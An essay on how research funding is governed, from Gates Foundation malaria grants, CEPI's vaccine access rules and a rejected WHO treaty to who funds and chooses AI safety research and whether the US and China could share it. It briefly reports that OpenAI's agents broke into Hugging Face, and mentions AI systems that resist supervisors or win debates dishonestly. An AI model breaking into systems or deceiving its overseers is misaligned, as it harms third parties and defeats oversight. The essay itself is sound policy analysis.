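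The money went to few organisations, most of them in rich countries. Twenty recipients shared 65 percent of it. Of the money that did not go to international bodies, American organisations received 82 percent and organisations in low- and middle-income countries received 5 percent. Of 231 grants to universities, 12 went to universities in low- and middle-income countries. PATH, based in Seattle like the foundation, received almost $1 billion, and McCoy and colleagues ask whether it was an independent grantee or an agent of the foundation. They add that the foundation seemed to choose projects largely through personal networks rather than independent peer review.

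In a letter, *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*, some malaria researchers with large Gates grants called it a serious flaw to count only the first recipient of each grant, since many recipients pass money on to poorer countries. McCoy and colleagues had acknowledged this limitation, which weakens their figures on where the money ended up but not their concern about who made the decisions. If an organisation in Seattle pays a laboratory in Ghana to run a trial, the money reaches Ghana, but the Seattle organisation still chose the trial.

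The best defence of the foundation is that it paid for research that hardly anyone else would fund. The world spent only $84 million a year on malaria research in the late 1990s, and the foundation helped roughly triple that. In an editorial published with the study in 2009, The Lancet called the foundation's contribution to global health funding "astonishing", but urged it to explain its decisions and match its grants more closely to the burden of disease. The foundation declined the journal's invitation to respond to the study. Without the foundation's money, the world would probably have done much less malaria research and chosen it no more democratically. But this defence weakens as a donor grows, because scientists and other funders start to plan around its choices.

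Malaria research changed direction after Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of the disease in 2007. According to KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research*, the foundation began to emphasise a vaccine that would stop mosquitoes from spreading the parasite. A vaccinated person could still catch malaria but could not pass it on. Such a vaccine would help eradicate malaria, but parents might prefer one that protects their own child.

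In February 2008 the New York Times reported on a memo by Arata Kochi, the head of WHO's malaria programme. Kochi wrote that the Gates Foundation's money had locked the world's leading malaria scientists into a "cartel". He said that because their funding was linked, each had an interest in protecting the others' work, and WHO struggled to get independent reviews. The foundation replied that it held no researchers captive and encouraged outside review, according to Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?*. Kochi had a stake in the dispute, since WHO was competing with the foundation for influence over malaria policy.

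### Researchers and campaigners with a cause

WHO and scientists funded by the Gates Foundation were arguing at the time about whether to give infants malaria drugs as a precaution. Health workers would give a full dose at routine vaccination visits, whether or not the infant was infected. *When "Good Evidence" Is Not Enough* (D'Souza and Parkhurst, 2018) reconstructed the dispute from documents and interviews with 29 people, including WHO and foundation staff.

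In 2001 a trial in Tanzania found that the treatment cut malaria episodes in infants by 59 percent. Two years later the researchers formed a consortium with other scientists and staff from WHO and UNICEF, and the foundation paid for it. The consortium promised to answer the remaining scientific questions and "move the intervention into policy and practice" within five years. It therefore committed itself to a policy before it had results from most of its trials.

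WHO's expert group recommended the treatment in October 2006, although three of the trials were still unpublished. Early in 2007, new results showed severe adverse reactions that earlier trials had not reported. WHO cancelled the final review meeting, and in October its experts withdrew their recommendation until they had more data. Some of the consortium's researchers thought this delay was needless. The foundation had also asked the US Institute of Medicine for its own review. Several people central to the process found this irritating or thought it undermined WHO. The institute reported favourably in July 2008, and WHO's experts endorsed the treatment in April 2009. Across all the trials, it cut malaria episodes by 30 percent, about half the reduction in the first trial.

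The treatment was worth using, as the researchers argued, but WHO was right to wait for the safety data. Kochi's worry about vested interests still looks reasonable, because the people producing the evidence were also campaigning for a decision. The foundation could say that it had commissioned the kind of outside review it claimed to support, and the people interviewed doubted that the review changed WHO's decision.

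The foundation also funded research on giving malaria drugs to older children during the rainy season, and this caused no such fight. The researchers met WHO and national malaria officials in 2008 to ask what evidence a decision would require, and they formed no consortium to push for a policy. WHO recommended the treatment in 2012, six years after the first trial rather than eight. This was partly because the evidence was stronger, with the seasonal treatment preventing about 75 percent of malaria episodes across all the trials. By 2012 WHO had also created a new malaria advisory committee to make its decisions faster and more independent. Still, the comparison suggests that a shared donor does less harm when it does not also pay its researchers to promote a particular answer.

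Patients and campaigners can also draw money toward their disease. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier finding that in 2005 four large funders spent $1,029 for each death from HIV and only about $3 for each death from a noncommunicable disease. Much of that gap may have nothing to do with lobbying. If a $1 billion treatment programme cuts deaths from two million to one million, spending per death doubles from $500 to $1,000 because the programme worked. These funders also paid for a great deal of treatment and prevention, so the figures are weak evidence of how much they spent on research.

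The gap is much smaller for research itself. HIV, malaria and tuberculosis received about 80 percent of the research money for neglected diseases in the late 2000s. WHO estimated that in 2004 HIV killed about 2.0 million people, tuberculosis 1.5 million, malaria 0.9 million and diarrhoeal diseases 2.2 million. The three best-organised diseases therefore caused about two-thirds of these deaths, and most other neglected diseases kill far fewer people. The three diseases' share of the money was somewhat larger than their share of the deaths, but good organisation is not the only possible explanation. An HIV vaccine is very hard to develop, and rich countries also want one for their own citizens, while a cheap mixture of sugar, salt and water already saves many children with diarrhoea.

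Better evidence that advocacy works comes from the United States. The sociologist Rachel Kahn Best followed federal research funding for 53 diseases over 19 years and found in 2012 that advocacy groups had won more money for their diseases. It is harder to tell how far this applies to global health, where donors pay some of the campaigners. The Gates Foundation gave the International HIV/AIDS Alliance about $42 million, and it gave ActionAid almost $11 million to organise groups that would lobby European governments on the right to health. Campaigners may also bring in money that no other disease would have received. Patients have a legitimate claim to influence, which the Global Fund recognises by reserving a board seat for someone with one of the three diseases it targets.

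### Terms that companies would not accept

CEPI promised from the start that people who needed its epidemic vaccines would get them whether or not they could pay. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, and legal experts from WHO and Wellcome helped write CEPI's first access policy, which turned the promise into rules. In December 2018, CEPI's board replaced the policy with a two-page statement of principles.

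| | First policy | Policy from December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | CEPI would set limits on the price of a licensed vaccine | CEPI would work out prices with others in global health |
| Intellectual property | Specific commitments that CEPI could enforce | A general principle, with the terms left to each contract |
| Openness | CEPI would publish a summary of each contract's main terms unless its board approved an exception | Staff would summarise contracts for the board |

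In its *Open letter to CEPI Board Members* (2019), MSF called CEPI's new policy "an alarming step backwards" and said CEPI had given in to companies that disliked the old one. MSF's president had sat on the board until 2018, and nobody from civil society had filled the seat. *Battle over CEPI's access to vaccines policy deepens* (Ravelo, 2019) reports MSF's complaint that only seven voting members attended the December meeting. A vaccine company executive also chaired the five-person committee that proposed new board members.

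CEPI did not deny that companies had objected. According to *CEPI Board Reaffirms Commitment To Safeguard Access To New Vaccines* (Fletcher, 2019), it said the old rules had "proved to be a barrier to many potential partners" and that it could secure access better through individual contracts. Its board had always planned to review the policy after a year. Gagandeep Kang, an Indian scientist who missed the December vote, told Ravelo that the board had discussed the policy at length and that the short version stated CEPI's commitment clearly.

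Both sides therefore agreed that CEPI had relaxed its rules because companies would not accept them. CEPI no longer promised to publish a summary of each contract, so outsiders could not tell whether it had given up more than it had to, which would be capture, or had bargained sensibly because stricter terms would have left it with no one to make its vaccines. By March 2020 MSF was "cautiously optimistic" because a committee of CEPI's board had begun to check the access terms of every funding agreement.

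COVID-19 tested those contracts within months. The American consumer group Public Citizen obtained only two of them, both partly blacked out, for its report *Covax's Choices* (2020). CEPI had given Moderna up to $1 million for early work. Moderna's contract required it to follow the access policy but gave CEPI no right to let other companies make the vaccine. The two seem never to have signed the fuller agreement they had planned. Moderna's first publicly announced sales were to rich countries, and it reported charging $64 to $74 for two doses on smaller orders.

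Novavax accepted much stricter terms for $388 million. It agreed to charge reasonable prices and supply COVAX. If it broke its access commitments and did not fix the breach, CEPI could have another manufacturer make the vaccine. So the vaguer policy did not stop CEPI from writing strong contracts. The old policy might not have helped with Moderna either, because a company with large American government grants could have turned down CEPI's $1 million.

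Halabi, Gostin and colleagues (2023), in *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI)*, had access to 28 of CEPI's agreements with 17 partners. They found that CEPI got its best access terms from universities and small, new biotechnology firms, and weaker terms from large, established companies. Their work grew out of a review that CEPI published, and they interviewed only CEPI's own people, but this finding is more credible because it does not flatter CEPI.

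CEPI's strongest rights, which let it bring in other manufacturers, covered three vaccines that failed or arrived late. CureVac's first vaccine failed in its main trial in 2021, after the University of Queensland had abandoned its own, and Novavax did not win its first approvals until late that year. AstraZeneca agreed to supply 300 million doses without profit in return for $383 million from CEPI, but Halabi and colleagues attribute its no-profit promise largely to pressure from its university partners. Companies with the most promising products and other sources of money have the least reason to accept a funder's conditions.

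*Vaccine org CEPI under pressure to share pricing agreements* (Green, 2023) reports that campaigners were still asking CEPI to publish its pricing terms in December 2023. Meanwhile, CEPI tried to strengthen its position by urging governments negotiating a WHO pandemic agreement to restore a clause on conditions for publicly funded research, such as those on prices and technology sharing. If all public funders made similar demands, a company could not escape them by taking another government's money.

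### The treaty that governments declined

Governments had already rejected a more ambitious plan for binding rules on health research. In April 2012 a WHO expert group, chaired by the Norwegian physician John-Arne Røttingen, proposed a treaty to pay for research on the health needs of developing countries. Every government would spend at least 0.01 percent of its country's GDP on such research:

minimum spending = 0.0001 × GDP

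A country with a GDP of $3 trillion would owe $300 million a year, and one with a GDP of $30 billion would owe $3 million. Worldwide, contributions would total more than $6 billion a year, about twice what all funders were then spending on neglected diseases. Between 20 and 50 percent of the money would go into a common fund. The larger economy would pay $60 million to $150 million into the fund and could spend the rest on its own scientists or on partnerships such as DNDi. Because public money would already have paid for the research, manufacturers could sell the resulting medicines for little more than they cost to make.

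The treaty would have made it harder for governments to benefit from research that others paid for. It would also have weakened individual donors, who could no longer have threatened to withhold their whole contribution if they disliked the fund's priorities. It would not have removed the risk of capture by companies or researchers, because someone would still have had to choose the projects. WHO knew this risk well, because an earlier expert group on the same subject had lost the trust of many governments, partly because confidential drafts of its work had reached the drug industry's main international association.

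At WHO's assembly in May 2012, Kenya wanted governments to start negotiating a treaty. The United States, the European Union and Japan opposed this. They did not want an international agreement to fix part of their research budgets, especially so soon after the financial crisis, and preferred to improve voluntary coordination first. The United States was already spending close to 0.01 percent of its GDP on this research, so the treaty would mainly have required more from other countries. China, for instance, would have owed about $750 million a year. In November, governments agreed to collect better data and try a few demonstration projects, and put off further treaty talks.

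Voluntary pooling inside WHO achieved little. By 2016 governments had provided only a small part of the money WHO wanted for the demonstration projects. WHO's tropical disease programme designed a larger common fund, but governments did not finance it. In 2017 WHO opened an observatory that tracks who pays for health research. The observatory can show which diseases are neglected, but it has no money to spend on them.

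Donors did pool money outside WHO, in funds whose purposes they chose. The Japanese government, drug companies and the Gates Foundation set up the Global Health Innovative Technology Fund, which supports work on neglected diseases but requires its projects to include a Japanese partner. CEPI followed in 2017, with Røttingen as its first chief executive. Both raised new money for research that companies would not have paid for alone, but neither could require governments to contribute.

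Even a treaty cannot force a country to keep paying if it is willing to leave. The United States quit UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, in 1984 and stayed out for 18 years, and in January 2025 it announced that it would leave WHO. WHO's remaining members have still moved partway toward compulsory funding. In 2022 they agreed to raise their dues gradually until dues cover half of WHO's core budget. Once it takes effect, the pandemic agreement they adopted in May 2025 will require governments to have policies on access conditions for the research they fund. Each government can write its own conditions, and none has to spend a set amount on research.

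## Who pays for AI safety research now, and who chooses it?

Frontier labs probably pay for most AI safety research, and they choose what their own staff study. A few philanthropic funders, mostly American and British, pay for much of the work outside the labs. Governments spend more than they did three years ago, but mainly on testing models and defending against misuse. No international body directs much of this money. The closest is the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK government runs with other governments, companies and charities. It awarded £27 million in its first round, but its second round, which ministers had promised for summer 2026, did not open.

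### What the known figures count

Labs rarely publish what they spend on safety. In August 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the leading labs' plans involve training models to have a good character, using models to help supervise other models, and watching closely for bad behaviour. Some of this work also improves the product, so even the labs might struggle to say how much of their budgets goes to safety.

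Philanthropists and governments disclose more, though their figures cover different periods and purposes. Most of the amounts below come from the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026). The last two come from the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* and from Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution is a non-profit that Irving co-founded in 2026.

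| Funder or fund | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $330 million | All its grants on AI risk up to 2023 |
| Coefficient Giving | about $40 million | Expected grants from one 2025 call for technical safety research |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $204 million | Money directed to reducing AI risk up to June 2026, including gifts it advised on |
| Schmidt Sciences | $125 million | Five years of a programme on making AI benefit society, much of it outside safety |
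| Canada's AI safety institute | about C$27 million | Its wider research programme |
| AI Safety Fund | over $10 million | First commitments by companies and philanthropists, in 2023 |
| Alignment Project | over £27 million | Its first round, 2025–26 |
| Coefficient Giving | up to $160 million | One grant to Resolution, 2026 |

These amounts can't be added together. Some are totals over many years, others are promises, and a sum could count Schmidt Sciences' money twice because it also backs the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project.

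Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder on the list. It works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it also directed more than $100 million from other donors in 2024. It gave away more than $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, including global health, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026).

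A funder this large can shape a small field, much as the Gates Foundation shaped malaria research. The Paris Peace Forum writes that AI safety grew after 2016 largely because one foundation kept funding it, and that its preferences influenced fellowships, university grants and new organisations. Researchers working on AI and cybersecurity told the forum that they adapt their projects to what funders currently want, even when they think other gaps matter more. Relying on a few donors is also risky. A fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX committed about $30 million to AI safety in nine months, but it shut down when the exchange collapsed in 2022, and its grantees suddenly lost their support.

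Most governments fund AI testing but not outside research. Germany approved an AI security institute in June 2026 and Japan already has one, but neither funds external researchers. The American government's centre assesses models, some of them in classified settings, while the National Science Foundation, whose budget is under pressure, pays for university research. Britain has done more to fund outside researchers. Before the Alignment Project, it gave 20 grants of up to £200,000 for research on protecting systems such as hospitals and financial markets as they adopt AI, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

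HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, announces Britain's largest recent commitment. The plan gives the AI Security Institute an extra £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. It also gives £165 million to biosecurity, £60 million to AI-based cyber defences, and £70 million to a centre that will look for weaknesses in the country's computer systems. Most of this £415 million is meant to protect Britain from attackers and disease. Only the institute's £120 million is likely to pay for much alignment research, and the Treasury does not say how much of that, if any, will go to scientists outside the institute.

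### One dollar in four hundred

The Paris Peace Forum estimates that philanthropies spend roughly one dollar on AI safety and security research for every $400 the world invests in making AI more capable. According to a note in its paper, the estimate is based on about $200 million a year in philanthropic funding, from a book chapter published in 2025, and investment in AI capabilities "of the order of hundreds of billions of dollars per year", from Stanford University's AI Index.

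These inputs do not quite produce the ratio of one to 400, because 400 times $200 million is only $80 billion. If the world invests $300 billion a year, the ratio is one to 1,500.

The estimate also leaves out government spending and the labs' own safety research, and the labs' share could greatly change the ratio. If companies invested $200 billion a year in AI and spent an amount equal to 1 percent of that on safety, their $2 billion would be ten times the philanthropic total, and the ratio would fall to about one to 90. Investment on this scale must also pay for data centres and products, so the $400 in the comparison is not all research either. The $200 million is also out of date. If Resolution spends its whole grant over three years, that alone will add more than a quarter to the yearly figure.

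The ratio is therefore a poor measure of how much safety research the world does. It is better evidence that independent researchers have very little money compared with the companies they study. This is partly good news for an international body, which could match all the philanthropic funding in the estimate with $200 million a year. CGIAR's central funds are expected to receive slightly more than that in 2026, after deep cuts.

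### An international fund run by one government

Britain launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the other backers. They included Canada's AI safety institute, two British public research funders, Schmidt Sciences, several smaller donors and investors, Anthropic, and Amazon's cloud business, which offered up to £5 million in computing credits. Australia's government, OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. Three governments therefore backed the fund, but China and the European Union did not. Applicants from any country had to apply through a British government website.

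The AI Security Institute wrote the agenda around two questions. How can people stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when the systems try to? And how can they design systems that don't try in the first place? The institute's *Our priority research areas* divides these questions into problems for particular disciplines, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental, so that a mathematician or an economist could find one to work on.

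They admitted that some fields got more detail mainly because they or their collaborators had worked on them. This is a mild form of the problem CGIAR and WHO faced, where experts tend to favour their own part of a subject. The institute tried to offset it by accepting proposals on problems it had not listed and by pointing applicants to other people's lists, including those of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. An advisory board also helped guide the research focus. Most of its members were university professors, including Yoshua Bengio, but it also had a Google DeepMind researcher and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety non-profit Redwood Research.

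Applicants had six weeks to submit a short proposal, with up to 500 words on the problem and how they would solve it. Reviewers judged the proposals on the five criteria in the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*: whether the work was relevant, feasible, original and likely to be used, and whether the team could deliver it. The timetable allowed one week for this stage. More than 800 applications arrived, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, so reviewers would have had to assess more than 100 a day to keep to the schedule.

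The institute shortlisted 101 proposals. Each applicant then spent about four weeks improving the plan and budget with a "research sponsor", an expert assigned to help. A panel that excluded those sponsors scored the final versions, so that nobody judged a proposal they had helped to write. Each backer could also score applications by its own criteria before the final decision.

By late 2025 the fund had more good proposals than money. Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, wrote that about 100 proposals were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short. OpenAI's £5.6 million and other new gifts closed much of the gap. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced awards to 60 projects in eight countries, from a total of £27 million. The AI Security Institute reports that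 the winners work in fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science.

About one in 13 applications succeeded, and funded projects received an average of around £450,000. Applicants came from 42 countries but recipients from only eight, which may reflect where experienced alignment researchers work.

It is too early to know what the research will achieve, but the first round shows that scientists outside the labs will propose alignment projects in large numbers if someone offers to pay. The late gifts probably paid mostly for research that would not otherwise have happened, because they went to good proposals that the fund could not have afforded without them, though some of those teams might have found the money elsewhere.

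### Why the second round did not open

When the government announced the awards in February, it promised a second round for the summer, and the institute told applicants the same on its research priorities page. By August the institute had changed its website, without giving a reason, to say that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to run other academic grants.

The most likely explanation is that the people who ran the fund had left. Resolution launched in 2026 with Irving as its head, and its founders included Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the institute's alignment team. Other researchers from that team went with them. Resolution's launch announcement lists the Alignment Project as the team's previous work. The fund gives every finalist an expert adviser for a month, so it cannot easily continue without its experts.

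Neither organisation gives this as the reason. The backers may instead have been unwilling to pay again so soon, or the institute may have wanted to see results first. The £120 million that the Treasury announced in October makes a shortage of public money a less convincing explanation, but the announcement came too late to save a summer round.

If staff departures were the cause, the Alignment Project had a weakness that CGIAR and the health partnerships largely avoided. CGIAR's donors could replace the chair of its scientific committee from a large pool of qualified agricultural scientists. Few people can judge alignment proposals, and most of them can earn more elsewhere. The staff who left the Alignment Project went to another non-profit, Resolution, which pays well above the usual rates for non-profits and universities but does not match the shares that frontier labs give their staff.

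### The same experts, with more money

Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution has a base of $108 million. Another $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. At the exchange rate used for OpenAI's gift, the first round of the Alignment Project was worth about $36 million, less than a quarter of the $160 million Resolution could receive.

The two sums also reached researchers differently. The Alignment Project took almost seven months from launch to awards and spread the money over 60 teams. Resolution and Coefficient Giving took six weeks from their first conversation to a confirmed grant, and all the money went to one organisation. A handful of research directors at Resolution, reporting to Irving, will each choose the direction of their own area and whom to hire. The areas will depend partly on which directors join.

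Resolution's founders want mathematical arguments as well as experiments. They think the labs rely too heavily on experiments with today's models, which may not reveal how systems that are much more capable will behave. Irving gave 80,000 Hours an example from experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which two people argued about the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who did not know it. In theory, debate should favour the honest side, because a liar's opponent can point out the mistake. But a dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither debater could find the flaw.

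Labs hope to use AI systems to supervise other AI systems in a similar way. Irving says that current models can manage only a couple of turns of debate before their reasoning breaks down, so a lab that tests them may never run into this problem, though it might arise with a superintelligent system. Researchers can study the problem now with pen and paper, but a lab with a product to release next month has more urgent work.

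Resolution needed to persuade a donor that the labs were neglecting something important, so it had a stake in how it described their research. Irving himself says the labs' approach could work. Even if he is right about the gap, one donor and one organisation are now making a very large bet on how to fill it.

A slower process might not have chosen better projects. The Paris Peace Forum cites a study of American medical research grants in which reviewers who read the same application hardly agreed about it. But a public competition gives people without connections a chance, and sixty teams are unlikely to all make the same mistake. Resolution has tried to keep some of this variety by giving its directors autonomy. It will also set aside a small part of the grant for alignment research elsewhere, so some of the people who chose projects for a public fund will now choose a few to support with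 private money. Its founders acknowledge that hiring experienced researchers may leave other groups short of them.

### Do companies that pay influence the research?

Companies have the most obvious influence over the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, set it up with money from those companies and several philanthropists. According to the forum's *AI Safety Fund*, an organisation called Meridian Prime administers the fund independently, but the fund's mission follows the forum's.

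The fund's last call for proposals closed in January 2025 and covered cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents. These are real dangers, but the labs have their own reasons to study them, since they need to test for them before releasing a model. In any case, a fund of about $10 million is too small to have changed the direction of the field much.

In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its own product, to study the safety of models that anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The company had just released two such models, and its first suggested theme was how to make them safer to release. Researchers may propose other topics, and the work could well be useful. But a scientist who thinks nobody should release such models would probably look for funding elsewhere.

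The Alignment Project is better protected from its donors' influence. The companies give to a common fund, a government institute writes the agenda and oversees selection, and an expert panel reviews the proposals. OpenAI said its gift would not affect which projects were chosen and would only let the fund support more of the teams that had passed review, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The timing supports this, because OpenAI announced its gift several months after the institute drew up the shortlist. If OpenAI kept its word, its money worked like a donation to CGIAR's Window 1, which the donor cannot direct.

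The weak point is the rule that lets each backer score applications by its own criteria. Suppose the panel approves 80 proposals and the fund can afford 60. A company could then use its scores to favour the proposals it likes, without supporting any that the panel thought were bad. The 20 unfunded proposals would seem to have lost out only because money was short. The institute does not explain in its guidance how much weight a backer's scores carry. It also asked reviewers to consider how well research fitted the needs of industry or regulators, which may have helped projects that a lab could use.

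The fund's choices suggest that the companies did not turn it into an extension of their own laboratories. Much of the work it supports is theory, or comes from fields such as economics, and the labs do relatively little of either. OpenAI's research vice-president, Mia Glaese, welcomed this, saying that independent teams should test different assumptions and that the fund complemented OpenAI's internal work. But theoretical work poses little threat to a company, so a harder test would be a proposal to show that one of the backers' own products deceives its users. If the institute published each backer's scores alongside the panel's, outsiders could check whether such proposals did worse than their quality deserved.

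AI companies can influence research without giving cash. Independent scientists need access to the companies' best models, and the Paris Peace Forum found that most still depend on arrangements that the companies can withdraw. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. If the credits are worth the full £200 million, the two companies are contributing twice as much as the government, but the lab can spend the credits only on their products.

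Philanthropic money can give researchers more independence. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI asked two outside organisations to investigate. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of them, Redwood Research, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood did not need a fee from OpenAI to survive, so it could risk displeasing the company, although OpenAI still decided which organisations to invite.

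### Donors who own the companies

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Anthropic has since listed its shares. Berger's projection covers all causes, and nobody knows how much would go to AI safety. Even 1 percent would be $400 million a year, twice the total used in the Paris Peace Forum's ratio.

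Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading labs are to lose 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years, and suspects that some of the largest safety donors are heavily invested in AI. One respondent suggested that safety funding might matter less in that case, because AI progress would have slowed. That may be true if the technology disappoints, but investors could also leave a lab because a rival had overtaken it. Safety researchers would then lose their funding while AI was still advancing quickly.

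Rising share prices create a different problem, since donors whose wealth is in AI shares have a financial reason to avoid funding research that might lead governments to slow the industry down. They can still fund it, and those who worked at a lab may understand its dangers better than most. Resolution's founders stayed outside the labs partly so they could raise the alarm if alignment proved too hard. They hope to replace their single funder with a mixture of sources, and expect much of the new money in the field to come from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's listing.

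## Can rival governments agree on a shared research agenda?

Scientists from the United States and China agreed on a shared AI safety research agenda at meetings hosted by Singapore in 2025 and 2026, but their governments have not agreed to fund one together. Governments have reasons to hold back that scientists do not. Some safety research could strengthen a rival or expose secrets, and a joint budget would force governments to choose among good topics, while an agenda can list them all.

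### How the scientists reached agreement

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out a research agenda that more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed in Singapore on 26 April 2025. A committee of eight wrote the first draft, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and more than a dozen existing research agendas, several from frontier labs. Three of the eight worked at American universities, two at Tsinghua University in Beijing, two at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and one in Singapore. The committee revised the draft several times in response to participants' comments and kept to points of broad agreement.

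The American participants included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. The Chinese participants came mainly from universities and state-backed institutes, such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Staff from the British, French, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes also took part, but the only American official on the list worked for New York City. Everyone contributed as an individual, so their agreement did not bind any company or government. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also lists contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and a think tank under China's industry ministry, but it still lists none from an American federal agency.

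The 2025 agenda has three areas. Risk assessment measures how likely and severe a harm is, for example how often the travel agency's chatbot gives wrong legal advice. Development covers ways to build a system that behaves as intended, such as training the chatbot to admit when it doesn't know. Control means watching a finished system and stepping in when it goes wrong, perhaps by passing the customer to a human. It also includes the much harder problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors and may resist them.

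The participants did not have to agree on how dangerous AI is. Song and colleagues acknowledge that some experts think AI is likely to escape human control within several years, while others find this implausible. People on both sides could still support research into how likely it is.

Song and colleagues also label four topics "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that a developer would want its competitors to have, much as Boeing and Airbus both gain from sharing safety information. The four topics are the levels of risk at which developers should act, some tests for dangerous abilities, records of serious AI incidents, and studies of how well companies manage risk. For example, a lab that discovers that a new model could help criminals around the world may want to warn other labs so that they can prepare.

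All four topics concern detecting and responding to danger. None is in the development area, which contains much of alignment research, and work on supervising more capable systems also lacks the label. Song and colleagues write that they did not label every example, so the omission may not mean much. But a method that makes AI more reliable also makes it a better product, which gives a lab some reason to keep its best methods secret.

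### A list without a budget

The 2026 meeting added a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society for failures and misuse that get past other safeguards. The organisers also regrouped the priorities for policymakers under seven headings, including cyberattacks, child safety and loss of control. The headings cover about 35 research directions that experts considered most urgent. Cyberattacks come first, which the Paris Peace Forum takes as a sign of their new importance, but the order does not indicate how much more funders should spend on them.

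A fund with $70 million could give each research direction $2 million, enough for a few theorists but not for experiments on the scale of the largest models. To support larger projects, it would have to drop some directions, and governments might disagree about which ones. A country whose companies sell AI agents might favour research that makes agents reliable enough for more customers to buy, while a country that imports its AI might prefer tools for catching people who misuse it.

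CGIAR's advisers and the people who ran the Alignment Project had to make such choices because their budgets were limited. The scientists in Singapore hoped to "inform research funding" but had no money to divide, so their agreement is weaker evidence that rivals could run a fund together.

An unfunded list can still matter if a funder adopts it, as CEPI did with WHO's list of epidemic diseases. The Paris Peace Forum wants to guide funders in a similar way on AI and cybersecurity. It consulted researchers and funders in ten countries with CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation. In July 2026 it promised to turn these discussions into a joint research roadmap for public and philanthropic funding, with first results at its own meeting that November. The roadmap is meant to cover AI-enabled cyber risk, which is only one of Singapore's seven headings, and it cannot by itself oblige anyone to fund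 the research.

One researcher in the consultation doubted that a lack of research agendas was the main problem. "We already broadly know what we need to study," the researcher wrote. In this view, the field lacked shared infrastructure that would let different teams repeat and compare each other's experiments safely and at scale.

### Which research can rivals safely share?

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries would gain from preventing an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive weapons information. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) looks for AI research with similar properties.

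American and Chinese scientists already cooperate far more than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues report that researchers from these two countries collaborate more than those from any other pair. Since 2017 China has been the most common foreign partner for American researchers on AI safety papers, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author. The two governments held talks devoted to AI in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

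Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks when judging whether rivals can safely work on a topic together. The research might make AI more powerful everywhere. It might help a rival's AI catch up or pull ahead. The partners might have to reveal secrets, such as weaknesses in their power grids. And a dishonest partner might use the project to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

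They find that verification, which means checking that claims about an AI system or its chips are true, is a fairly good subject for cooperation. Evaluations, which test what AI systems can do, are harder to share. Here is how their reasoning applies to one topic from each area:

| Risk | Checking how much compute a training run used | Testing how well a model can carry out cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
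| More powerful AI everywhere | Very low, since counting compute doesn't improve a model | Low, though developers may train models to score well on the test |
| Help for a rival's AI | Low, if the tools only confirm what a country has already declared | High, since methods for drawing out a model's full ability could improve the rival's models |
| Exposure of secrets | Moderate, since inspectors might see chips and security systems | High, since realistic tests may require knowledge of a country's own weak points |
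| Openings for harm | Moderate, since a partner could build in a way to cheat | Moderate to high, if partners get access to each other's models |

The cyber test fails mainly because measuring an ability and improving it can require the same knowledge. To find out how dangerous a model is, testers have to get the best performance they can out of it. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. The instruction is useful in tests, but some developers have also built it into their products. A good test would also give a rival trying to develop a better cyberweapon a score to aim for.

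Joint work on tools for checking compute also has risks, but the partners could reduce them by developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find hidden flaws. They could also design the tools to work without detailed knowledge of either country's chips.

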